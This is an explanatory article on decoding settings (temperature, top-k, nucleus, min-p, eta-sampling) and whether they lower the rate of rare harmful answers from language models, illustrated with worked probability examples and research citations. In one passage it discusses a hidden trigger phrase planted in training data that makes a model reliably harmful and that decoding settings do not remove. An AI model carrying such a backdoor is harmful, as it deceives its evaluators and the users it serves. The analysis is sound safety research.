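# Do temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling make language models safer?

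## What do temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling do?

A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. Temperature, top-k sampling and nucleus sampling are decoding settings, which control how the software picks from those possibilities. Tight settings give plainer, more predictable writing than loose ones. Operators choose the settings mainly for the quality of the text, but they are also relevant to safety because tight settings make unlikely outputs rarer or rule them out. At a low temperature, a model that would otherwise give a harmful answer once in ten thousand tries may seem never to give it, though it is less clear whether the model itself has become any safer.

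### From scores to a token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step a neural network takes the text so far as its input (the user's prompt plus whatever the model has already written) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A vocabulary commonly holds tens of thousands of tokens or more. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

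P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The resulting probabilities form the next-token distribution. An exponential is always positive, so every token gets a probability above zero, even if it would fit the text badly. The software draws one token from the distribution and adds it to the text, then runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the network produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. Drawing from the unmodified distribution is called pure sampling.

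Decoding settings take effect after the network computes its logits and before the next token is sampled. For a given text, the network computes the same logits at every setting.

A toy vocabulary of five tokens illustrates the differences. At one step, tokens A to E have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01.

### Temperature and greedy decoding

Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before the softmax:

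P_T(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

This has the same effect as raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. T = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, values below 1 sharpen it, and values above 1 flatten it.

At T = 0.5 the power is 2. Squaring the five probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225, 0.0016 and 0.0001, which add up to 0.3642. Dividing by that total gives token E a probability of 0.00027, about 36 times lower than its original 0.01. At T = 2 the power is one half, and the same calculation with square roots raises E's probability to 0.051. A is 50 times as likely as E at T = 1, 2,500 times as likely at T = 0.5, and only about 7 times as likely at T = 2.

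E never reaches zero, though. At T = 0.1 its probability is around 10⁻¹⁷, and nobody would ever see it, but the formula gives a positive number at every temperature above zero. Only in the limit does it vanish. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most probable token, and always taking that token is greedy decoding:

next token = argmaxᵢ P(i)

(A temperature of exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats that setting as greedy decoding.)

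*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a real model, prompted with a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". At T = 1 the model assigns "light" a probability of 98.3% and "water" 0.1%. At T = 3 these probabilities are 34.4% and 3.4%.

### Truncation

Truncation is blunter. A truncation rule picks an allowed set of tokens at each step, sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales what remains. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, write the general form as

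P′(i) = P(i) / Z if i is in the allowed set, and 0 otherwise

where Z is the total probability of the allowed set. The common methods differ only in how they choose that set:

- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, sorts the tokens from most to least probable and keeps the first m, where m is the smallest number for which P(1) + … + P(m) ≥ p.
- Min-p sampling keeps every token with P(i) ≥ b × P(1), where P(1) is the probability of the top token and b is a fraction that Nguyen and colleagues recommend setting between 0.05 and 0.1.
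- Epsilon sampling keeps every token with P(i) > ε, a fixed threshold. Hewitt and colleagues mention 0.0003 as an example.

A fixed threshold can exclude every token when the distribution is very flat. Tan, Wu and Howard (2025) point out in *p-less Sampling* that implementations then fall back on a default, such as the most probable token.

Applied to the five-token example, the rules give these results:

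| Setting | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling (T = 1) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.686 | 0.247 | 0.062 | 0.0044 | 0.00027 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.364 | 0.282 | 0.199 | 0.103 | 0.051 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p, b = 0.1 | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0 | 0 |
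| Epsilon, ε = 0.02 | 0.505 | 0.303 | 0.152 | 0.040 | 0 |

Nucleus sampling at 0.9 keeps three tokens because A and B add up to only 0.80, and including C brings the total to 0.95. The zeros in the table are exact. Truncation shrinks the distribution's support, the set of outcomes with nonzero probability, while any temperature above zero leaves it unchanged. Truncation also redistributes the removed probability among the remaining tokens, so A, which every rule in the table keeps, rises from 0.50 to 0.625 under top-k.

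Of the rules above, only epsilon sampling removes every token below a fixed probability. The cutoff in nucleus sampling varies with the context. Hewitt and colleagues report that after the words "My name", GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019) gives "is" a probability of 0.96. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 therefore keeps only "is" and discards "was" along with the nonsense. In general, it can discard a token with a probability of up to 1 − p, which is 5% here. After the single word "The", nucleus sampling on the same model allows more than ten thousand tokens. Their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so some of them must have a probability below 0.01%.

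Top-k keeps the same number of tokens whatever the context. In *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling*, Zhou, Keuper and Fritz (2024) built a tree of English Wikipedia sentences and measured how far down a model's ranking one must go to cover every word that follows a given opening in those sentences. That depth varied drastically from one opening to another, and they treat top-k as a baseline with no ability to adapt. When there are few sensible continuations, a large k lets in bad ones, and rescaling then makes them more likely.

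Min-p is the newest of the four rules, and the case for it is contested. Nguyen and colleagues designed it for high temperatures. In the rainbow example at T = 3, it keeps only "light" and "sunlight", while nucleus sampling also keeps "water". They reported better quality and more diversity than other samplers. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalyzed the human ratings, ran new tests on grade-school mathematics problems, and found no consistent advantage for min-p once each sampler got the same amount of tuning. The dispute is about the quality of the text and doesn't affect the rule's definition or the exact zeros it produces.

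Operators often combine temperature with truncation, and the order of the steps matters. In the example, nucleus sampling at 0.9 allows three tokens if it comes before temperature. If T = 2 is applied first, the top three tokens add up to only 0.85, so D is allowed as a fourth. If T = 0.5 is applied first, only two tokens are allowed, and C, which the model gave a 15% chance, becomes impossible. Top-k allows the same set in either order because temperature never changes the ranking. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) reports that, of two popular programs for running open models, transformers applies temperature before truncation by default and llama.cpp applies it after. A report that gives only "temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9" therefore doesn't fully determine which tokens are allowed.

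Older documentation from Hugging Face, the company behind the transformers library, lists a default top-k of 50 and a default top-p of 1.0, the value that turns nucleus sampling off. Someone who used those defaults and thought they were doing plain sampling was in fact sampling from only the 50 most likely tokens at each step.

### Why people invented these methods

Top-k and nucleus sampling were developed to improve the quality of generated prose, not its safety. In *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) trained models on about 300,000 stories from an online writing forum. The usual way to generate text at the time was beam search, which keeps several partial continuations and looks for the one with the highest total probability. It produced short, generic text full of stock phrases. Completely random sampling introduced very unlikely words, which made the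 text that followed worse because the model had not been trained on such mistakes. They instead sampled each word from the ten most likely.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) studied the same two failures more closely in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* and introduced nucleus sampling as a remedy. They had GPT-2 Large continue thousands of web documents for up to 200 tokens under different settings. Their measures included how often a passage ended stuck in a repeating phrase, and perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens in a text.

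| Method | Passages ending in repetition | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |

Pure sampling almost never loops, but its text is far less predictable than human writing. Holtzman and colleagues blame the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens whose tiny probabilities add up to too much. If each step has a 1% chance of producing a token from this tail, a 200-token passage has about an 87% chance of containing at least one. That token then becomes part of the input for every later step, and the text drifts. One of their samples, a news story about stranded whales, mentions a "white-bat and umidauda migration".

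Greedy decoding fails for a different reason. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next one, so once a loop begins, the most probable token is usually the one that continues it. The cause of this tendency is still disputed. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two families of explanation, one based on repetition in the training text and the other on the trained network itself, and notes that nobody has measured a broad set of independently trained models in the same way.

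Truncation gives some tokens a probability of exactly zero, which can trap a model in a bad state, such as a repetition loop, as well as keep it out of one. Chen and Wang prove that temperature alone never makes another repetition certain, because every step keeps some chance of leaving the loop. Nucleus sampling can remove that chance. With p = 0.9, once the token that continues the loop reaches a probability of 0.9, it is the only token that can be sampled. Chen and Wang also repeated sentences up to 200 times in the input of open models and computed what each sampler would do next. Under nucleus sampling at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages had no way out during the last ten repetitions. Under pure sampling, every passage still had one.

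### Base, safety-tuned and RL-tuned models

How much a decoding setting changes a model's output depends on the model's next-token probabilities, which depend on its training. A base model is trained only to predict text. A safety-tuned model is trained further, on example answers or human preferences, to refuse harmful requests. An RL-tuned model is trained further by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. These categories overlap because developers often apply several kinds of training to one model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models trained in stages. The Allen Institute for AI and its collaborators first trained a base model on nearly six trillion tokens, then trained it on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding.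 A variant called RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The team released the model at every stage, so outsiders can compare the versions.

Further training usually narrows the distribution before any decoding setting applies. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measure this with a "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens. It is the exponential of the average entropy per token, about 3.2 for the five-token step above. In Meta's Llama models, tuning to follow instructions and human preferences made the branching factor two to five times smaller overall. At the start of an answer, it could fall by as much as a factor of ten, from 12 to 1.2. Truncation has little to remove when so few plausible tokens are left, which Yang and colleagues use to explain why decoding settings affect tuned models less than base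 models.

### The cause or only its visibility

Suppose an operator tightens the settings and a harmful answer stops appearing. Has its cause gone, or only its visibility?

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues gave competition mathematics problems to models that write out long chains of reasoning. Under greedy decoding, a small model trained on a larger one's output looped in 30% of its answers, while the larger model looped in 4%. Raising the temperature got rid of most of the looping, but the small model's answers were still much longer than the larger model's. The researchers concluded that the small model still had the learning errors that caused the loops, and they call temperature a stopgap.

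Harmful answers may or may not follow the same pattern. Changing the settings doesn't change the network's logits, so in a narrow sense it removes nothing from the model. But some bad outputs could be accidents of sampling, like the umidauda, caused mostly by a stray token that sent the text off course. Preventing the stray token would remove the cause of a harmful answer that arose this way. Cutting off one unlikely opening does very little, though, if the network has learned to produce the harmful answer and would reach it from many other openings.

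## Which rare harmful behaviours can they remove?

Decoding settings act on one token at a time, but whether an answer is harmful depends on the whole answer. A setting's effect on a rare harmful answer therefore depends on why the answer is rare. Truncation can remove an answer that is rare because it contains one very unlikely token. But an answer can also be rare when all its tokens are fairly likely, and tighter settings don't remove these answers and can even make them more common.

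### From tokens to whole answers

The probability of an answer y with n tokens (counting the end marker) is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it:

P(y) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Truncation divides the probability of each token it keeps by Z, the total probability of the allowed set at that step. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, multiply the steps together, which gives

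P′(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ) if every token of y is in the allowed set at its step, and 0 otherwise

Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, describe truncation as pruning a tree. Each branch is a possible next token and each leaf is a finished answer. An answer remains possible only if every branch leading to it is kept, so a single cut near the root removes every answer beyond it.

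Top-k and nucleus sampling rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep to sum to 1, so an answer that survives never becomes less likely. Nucleus sampling keeps at least p of the probability at every step, so it can multiply the probability of an n-token answer by at most p⁻ⁿ. For p = 0.9, that limit is about 8 for a 20-token answer and about 38,000 for a 100-token answer. For p = 0.95, the limits are about 2.8 and 169.

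The same ceiling applies to the combined probability of all harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) defines query risk as the probability that a model's answer to a fixed prompt is harmful. If no answer is longer than n tokens, nucleus sampling can multiply the query risk by at most p⁻ⁿ.

Nucleus sampling can make a rare harmful answer certain. Suppose a harmful answer is 100 tokens long, each of its tokens has a probability of 0.9, and choosing any other token leads to a harmless answer. Pure sampling produces the harmful answer about once in 38,000 tries. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps only that answer's token at each step, so it produces the answer every time. It can make repetition loops inescapable in the same way, by removing every token that would end them.

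Top-k has no comparable ceiling. The least it can keep, as Gareev and colleagues note, is k divided by the size of the vocabulary, which happens when all tokens are equally likely. The Pythia models in their experiments have a vocabulary of 50,432 tokens, so with k = 50 a single step could multiply an answer's probability by about 1,000, and two such steps by a million. (The bound for a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions, has one factor of 1/q for the whole action instead of one factor per token.)

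### How close real models come to the ceiling

These are worst cases. *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies* (Kempton and Burrell, 2025) shows that nucleus sampling often keeps much more of the probability than p. If it kept 97% at a typical step, the factor at 100 tokens would be 21 instead of 38,000. Kempton and Burrell also compared pairs of 100-token continuations from Meta's Llama 2 and found that top-k and temperature shifted their relative odds a lot, while nucleus sampling shifted them less.

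Tuned models probably stay further below the ceiling. In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) drew 2,000 answers per setting from a version of Llama 2 tuned on human preferences, and applied an accept-or-reject test that corrects for rescaling at every step. More than 95% of the answers passed at every setting, so the correction factor can't have varied much between answers. This is weak evidence about very rare answers, though, because a sample of 2,000 is unlikely to contain an answer that the model gives once in a million tries, and that answer may well include unusual steps where truncation removes more.

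Gareev and colleagues tried rescaling probabilities once, over whole answers, instead of at each token. This is equivalent to discarding the whole draft and starting again whenever a forbidden token comes up, whereas ordinary truncation redraws only that token. Restarting leaves the relative odds of the surviving answers unchanged, while redrawing single tokens favours answers that pass through steps where much of the probability lies outside the allowed set. On four Pythia models, rescaling once mostly gave worse text, which was shorter and more repetitive. Operators therefore have little reason to give up ordinary truncation, even though it distorts the odds.

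A large gain for one harmful answer also doesn't have to mean a large gain in query risk, because truncation may have removed other harmful answers. Let r(i) be the chance that the answer turns out harmful after token i. After a cut at one step, the risk is

Σ P(i) × r(i) / Z, summed over the allowed tokens

The cut lowers the risk only if the removed tokens would have led to harm more often than the tokens it keeps. But the rules remove tokens based only on their probability, regardless of r(i).

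The effect of a setting therefore depends on where the harmful answers lie in the tree. The table gives the query risk for four invented prompts.

| Prompt | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Top-k, k = 50 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | Min-p, b = 0.1 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare opening | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No rare step | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0 or 100% |
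| Likeliest path is harmful | 0.6% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 100% |
| Split refusals | 35% | 90% | 35% | 38% | 100% | 100% |

### One rare opening

When a safety-tuned model receives a harmful request, it might give the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.98 and one compliant opening, which would lead to a harmful answer, a probability of 0.001. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 keeps only the refusal token, whose probability already exceeds 0.9, so the compliant opening becomes impossible. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and leaves the compliant opening at about one in a million, while a milder temperature of 0.7 leaves it at about one in 19,000.

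Top-k with k = 50 keeps the compliant opening and slightly raises its probability. All the other tokens have a combined probability of 0.019, and at most 19 of them can be as likely as the compliant opening, so it ranks 21st at worst.

The difference between a one-in-a-million risk and zero risk can matter for a large service. Angell and colleagues calculate that if each query has a one-in-a-million risk of producing a harmful output, a million queries a day will produce one a day on average. Nucleus sampling would produce none of these outputs.

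Real refusals often resemble this example. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, note that refusals use such predictable wording that a few tokens are usually enough to recognise one. They also took prompts that seven open models refused under greedy decoding and sampled new answers at a temperature of 2. On average, 91.9% of the new answers were still coherent refusals.

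Truncation works here because the rest of the distribution is so concentrated. In a flatter distribution, truncation can keep the same token at the same probability of 0.001. Suppose the refusal token has probability 0.6 and 400 other tokens have 0.001 each. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 then keeps 300 of the 400 and makes each slightly more likely. Min-p at 0.1 would remove all 400, since its cutoff would be 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.

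Nucleus sampling would instead remove the refusal if the compliant opening had a probability of 0.98 and the refusal had 0.001, just as it removes "was" after "My name" in the GPT-2 example from Hewitt and colleagues.

### No rare step

Suppose a harmful answer requires twenty particular choices in a row, each between two tokens with probability 0.5. The answer's probability is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, much the same as that of the rare opening at T = 0.5. Here, none of the settings makes the harmful answer less likely. Temperature leaves two equal probabilities equal, nucleus sampling at 0.9 keeps both tokens because one alone covers only 0.5, and top-k keeps both for any k above 1.

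Greedy decoding is the exception. If a harmful answer is tied for most likely, greedy decoding will either never give it or always give it, depending on how the software breaks the tie. *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* (2025) defines top-k selection as breaking ties arbitrarily, and greedy decoding is top-k with k = 1.

Exact ties are unusual, but near ties behave in almost the same way. If the harmful token has a probability of 0.49 at each of the twenty steps, the probability of the full harmful answer is about one in 1.6 million at T = 1, and a temperature of 0.5 only lowers it to one in 2.4 million. Greedy decoding never produces the answer. If the harmful token has a probability of 0.51 instead, the probability of the full answer at T = 1 is about one in 700,000, but greedy decoding always produces it.

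Nearly every long answer has a low total probability, so a low total doesn't show that an answer is odd. With a branching factor of 1.2, which is low even for a tuned model, a typical 100-token answer has a probability of about one in 80 million. A harmful plan written in ordinary sentences can have the same total probability as a harmless one of the same length, and contain no token that truncation would remove.

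### The likeliest path is harmful

Suppose a harmful answer takes ten steps. At each step, the harmful token has a probability of 0.6, and the only other token, which leads to a harmless answer, has a probability of 0.4. Under pure sampling, the model completes the harmful answer with a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

Lowering the temperature makes the harmful token more likely at every step. At T = 0.5 its probability rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69, and the probability of the whole harmful answer rises to 2.5%. The probability of that answer is 29% at T = 0.2 and 84% at T = 0.1, and greedy decoding always produces it. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 changes nothing because it keeps both tokens, but at any p up to 0.6 it keeps only the harmful token, which makes it equivalent to greedy decoding.

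In this example, a test with greedy decoding would make the model look much worse than it is at T = 1, where 99.4% of its answers are harmless. But an operator who lowered the temperature as a precaution would make the model more dangerous.

### Refusals that split their probability

A model can also refuse most of the time even though its most likely opening is not a refusal. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem. Different wordings of one idea, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for the same probability, so the most probable string may not express the most probable meaning.

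Suppose one compliant opening has a probability of 0.35, and thirty refusal openings share the remaining 0.65 equally, at about 0.022 each. At T = 1, the model refuses 65% of the time. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 keeps the compliant opening and 26 of the refusals, which raises the query risk from 35% to 38%. Top-k with k = 5 keeps the compliant opening and four refusals, which raises the risk to 80%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 alone raises it to 90%, and greedy decoding always complies. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers the risk to 12%.

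Min-p is especially sensitive to the choice of b here. With b = 0.1, its cutoff is 0.035, which removes all thirty refusals, so the model always complies. With b = 0.05, the cutoff is 0.0175, which removes none, and the risk stays at 35%. Both values are within the range recommended in the original min-p paper.

This situation is probably uncommon when safety-tuned models get plainly harmful requests, because their refusals are so uniform. It seems more likely in base models, which haven't been trained on stock refusals. Tuned models may more often have one standard refusal and many ways of complying. If the refusal has a probability of 0.35 and thirty compliant openings share the other 0.65 equally, the risk of compliance falls from 65% to 20% under top-k with k = 5, to 10% at T = 0.5 and to zero under greedy decoding. A greedy test of that prompt would show a refusal every time, even though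 the model complies in about two thirds of its answers at T = 1.

### Sharpening tokens is not sharpening answers

A low temperature can favour an unlikely answer. In the ten-step example, if leaving the path at the first step always leads to one fixed refusal, that refusal has a probability of 40%. This makes it 66 times as likely as the harmful answer, but greedy decoding never gives it. Kempton and Burrell prove more generally that as the temperature goes to zero, sampling converges on the greedy answer, which need not be the most likely whole answer.

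Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that a low temperature sharpens the distribution over whole answers. That would mean raising the probability of each complete answer to a power α = 1/T and rescaling once:

answer-level: P(y)^α / Σ P(y′)^α, summed over all possible answers y′

Ordinary temperature rescales at every step instead. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes the result as

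token-level: P(y)^α / (S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ)

where each S is the sum, over the vocabulary, of the next-token probabilities raised to the power α. The two formulas agree only if the product of the S terms is the same for every answer, and normally it isn't. With α = 2, a step with one certain token has S = 1, while a coin flip has S = 0.5. Squaring the probability of one side of the coin gives 0.25, and dividing by 0.5 brings it back to 0.5. Token-level temperature therefore doesn't penalise an answer for passing through many evenly balanced choices, whereas answer-level sharpening does.

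This can reverse the effect on safety. Suppose one opening has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single fixed refusal. Another has 0.6 and leads to three equally likely harmful answers, so each of those has 0.2. With α = 2 the two methods weigh the openings differently:

| | Weight of refusal | Weight of harmful answers | Query risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharpening | 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 60% |
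| Token-level | 0.4² = 0.16 | (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)² = 0.36 | 69% |
| Answer-level | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.12 | 43% |

Token-level temperature adds up the probabilities of an opening's possible continuations and then squares the total. Answer-level sharpening squares the probability of each complete answer before adding them up, so it favours openings with a few very likely continuations.

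The gap between token-level and answer-level sharpening widens as answers get longer. If the harmful opening led to ten coin flips instead of three fixed answers, the risk would still be 69% at the token level but about 0.2% at the answer level. In the ten-step example, if every way of leaving the path leads to its own fixed refusal, a temperature of 0.5 raises the risk from 0.6% to 2.5%, while answer-level sharpening with α = 2 lowers it to about 0.015%.

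Answer-level sharpening isn't safer than token-level temperature in general. If the harmful answer is the single fixed text, with a probability of 40%, and the refusals are the three varied ones, token-level temperature lowers the probability of harm to 31% and answer-level sharpening raises it to 57%.

Operators can't simply switch to exact power sampling, because it requires a sum over all possible answers that is far too large to compute. Karan and Du, who wanted better answers to mathematics, coding and science questions, approximate it by repeatedly revising a draft. Their program picks a random point, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on how probable the two versions are. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports that this takes about 8.8 times as much computation as ordinary sampling on a set of mathematics problems. *A Critical Look at Power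 Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that such samplers, including later ones, don't reproduce the intended distribution accurately with a realistic amount of computation.

### Rare outputs and rare inputs

In all the examples so far the prompt is fixed and only the output varies. But a harmful behaviour can also be rare because the prompts that cause it are rare. Angell and colleagues separate these two axes of risk, and write that existing evaluations mostly search for dangerous inputs and draw only one or a few outputs for each. The overall rate of harmful answers combines both:

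overall rate = Σ (how often prompt c arrives) × (query risk of c)

Decoding settings change only the second factor.

Suppose two models each give about one harmful answer in 100,000 conversations. The first has a query risk of one in 100,000 on every prompt, and its harmful answers always start with the same rare opening, like the one above. The second is harmless unless a prompt contains a certain unusual phrase, which happens once in 100,000 conversations. When the phrase appears, the harmful opening has a probability of 0.95. An operator who only counted harmful answers could hardly tell the two models apart.

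Nucleus sampling at 0.9 removes the first model's harmful answers. In the second model, nucleus sampling keeps only the harmful opening whenever the phrase appears, so the query risk on those prompts rises from 95% to 100%. Greedy decoding also raises it to 100%, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to at least 99.7%. Top-k with k = 50 leaves it at 95% or slightly above. The second model's harmful behaviour is rare overall but likely when its trigger appears, so none of these settings removes it. The trigger could be a phrase that someone planted in the training data or a kind of request that nobody thought to test.

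Each token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next step, so a rare output can also become a rare input within a single answer. If the model would occasionally write a phrase that triggers harmful behaviour, truncation may prevent that. It can't prevent a user, a web page or another program from supplying the phrase in the prompt.

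## Does truncation keep a model within its training data?

In theory, truncation can keep a model within its training data if the model's errors are small enough and of the right kind. On this theory, the long tail of unlikely tokens is a by-product of training, so cutting it off should leave only tokens that a human writer might have used. This is the best theoretical argument for truncation, but it only concerns whether text is plausible, and such text can still be harmful.

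### The tail as smoothing

During training, a model predicts the next token of real text and is penalised by −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty grows without limit as P approaches zero, so training favours giving every token at least a little probability. Hewitt and colleagues add that large models usually see each piece of training text only once, so every new batch can contain unexpected tokens.

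They describe the resulting next-token distribution as a mixture:

P(i) = λ × P\*(i) + (1 − λ) × Q(i)

Here P\* is the true distribution that the training text came from, and Q is a smoothing distribution close to uniform over the vocabulary. The weight λ varies with the context but stays near 1, with a lower limit of, for example, 0.8. On this account, truncation aims at "desmoothing", which means estimating the support of P\* and discarding everything else.

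The idea comes from older models that counted short word sequences. A 5-gram model estimates the probability of a word from how often it followed the previous four words. Most sequences never occur in the training text, so engineers mixed in a small uniform distribution to avoid zero probabilities. Hewitt and colleagues generated text from such a smoothed model, and it read normally until the model drew a word that had never followed the previous four. The model had no counts for the new context, so it sampled from the uniform distribution alone and produced strings like "uncle cowork Carssoild Gareth". Engineers don't add a uniform distribution to neural networks, so for today's models the mixture is an idealisation.

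Two principles for a good cutoff follow from it. The first is to keep any token with a high absolute probability. A token outside the true support gets its probability only from Q. With λ = 0.8 and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 0.2 / 50,000, or four in a million, so a token with a much higher probability must be one that writers use. The second is to cut only tokens that are also unlikely relative to the other tokens. Thousands of words can follow "The", each with a small probability, so the cutoff should be lower there. The second principle assumes that flat distributions contain less smoothing, which Hewitt and colleagues call probably their most tenuous assumption.

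Nucleus sampling breaks the first principle. When a document starts with "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so nucleus sampling at 0.95 makes every other Donald impossible. Epsilon sampling breaks the second, because its fixed cutoff removes most of the words that could follow "The". Hewitt and colleagues proposed eta-sampling to respect both. It keeps every token with P(i) > η, where

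η = min(ε, √ε × exp(−H))

and H is the entropy of the next-token distribution. With ε = 0.0009, the cutoff is 0.0009 as long as the branching factor, exp(H), is below about 33. At a branching factor of 1,000 it falls to 0.00003. In 294 comparisons of long documents, human raters preferred eta-sampling 159 times and nucleus sampling 118 times.

Which words eta-sampling keeps still depends on its setting, ε. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) repeated the "Donald" test with what must have been a much larger ε. This time eta-sampling also kept only "Trump" and discarded "Glover", which had a probability of 0.6%.

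### A threshold with a guarantee

Finlayson and colleagues also proved when a cutoff works, without assuming that the errors are uniform. Let δ be the most by which the model underestimates the log-probability of any token:

log P\*(i) − log P(i) ≤ δ for every token i

If a model gives every token at least exp(−δ) times its true probability, it can't overestimate any token's probability by more than 1 − exp(−δ). A sampler that keeps only tokens the model scores above a threshold of at least 1 − exp(−δ) therefore discards every token whose true probability is zero.

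The proof starts with a token that never occurs in the true distribution. The other tokens have a total true probability of 1, and the model gives each of them at least exp(−δ) times its true probability, so together they receive at least exp(−δ). Because the model's probabilities also add up to 1, at most 1 − exp(−δ) is left for the token that never occurs.

| δ | Share of its true probability that every token receives, at least | Threshold needed |
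|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 99.97% | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.00995 |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 0.095 |
| 0.223 | 80% | 0.20 |
| 0.693 | 50% | 0.50 |

For δ = 0.01 the threshold is about 1%, which is already severe. After "My name is", GPT-2 gives the most likely name, "David", a probability of only 1.1%, and the 21st most likely name 0.5%. At δ = 0.02 the threshold would be 1.98%, and no name would pass. The sampler would then need a default, which the guarantee wouldn't cover. An epsilon cutoff of 0.0003 has the guarantee only if the model never gives a genuine token less than 99.97% of its true probability.

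The fourth row shows how much the smoothing account relies on errors being spread evenly. If λ = 0.8, every genuine token receives at least 80% of its true probability, and the theorem requires a threshold of 0.20. The smoothing account puts the threshold at about 0.000004 for the same model. The theorem allows for the worst case, in which all of the misplaced 20% of probability goes to one wrong token, while the smoothing account spreads it evenly over 50,000 tokens. The small cutoffs people use in practice therefore depend on the errors being spread out.

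The guarantee applies to fixed thresholds, not to top-k or nucleus sampling as such. Both methods amount to a threshold that changes at every step, and that threshold can fall below 1 − exp(−δ). Top-k with k = 50 always keeps at least one token with a probability of 2% or less, because fifty probabilities can't all exceed 2%, and its last few tokens are usually far less likely than that. Nucleus sampling removes more tokens than the theorem requires after "Donald" but far too few after "The".

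Nobody can measure δ directly for natural language, because P\* is unknown. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, instead used an artificial language in which they knew the exact probability of every sentence. To make it, they trained a GPT-2-sized network on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language. They then trained new models on a million sentences generated by this network and tested them on 500,000 others. The new models underestimated the probability of genuine sentences, especially the rarest, and overestimated the probability of ill-formed ones. More training data reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

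These results fit the smoothing account, but they make it doubtful that δ is very small. LeBrun and colleagues measured errors for whole sentences. Those errors add up over tokens, so a model can't underestimate the natural log of an n-token sentence's probability by more than nδ. If a model gave one 20-token sentence a tenth of its true probability, δ would have to be at least 0.115, which means a threshold of about 11%. Because δ is the worst case over all tokens, it may not be small even in today's much larger and better-trained models, however low their average error.

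### The softmax bottleneck

One known source of error, the softmax bottleneck, spreads unevenly. A network condenses the text so far into a list of d numbers, the hidden state, and its last layer multiplies that list by a fixed matrix to produce one logit per token. In GPT-2 XL, 1,600 numbers determine 50,257 logits. As a result, a table of the model's log-probabilities for many contexts has a rank (roughly, the number of independent patterns in it) of at most d + 1. If the table of true log-probabilities has a higher rank, the model can't match it exactly.

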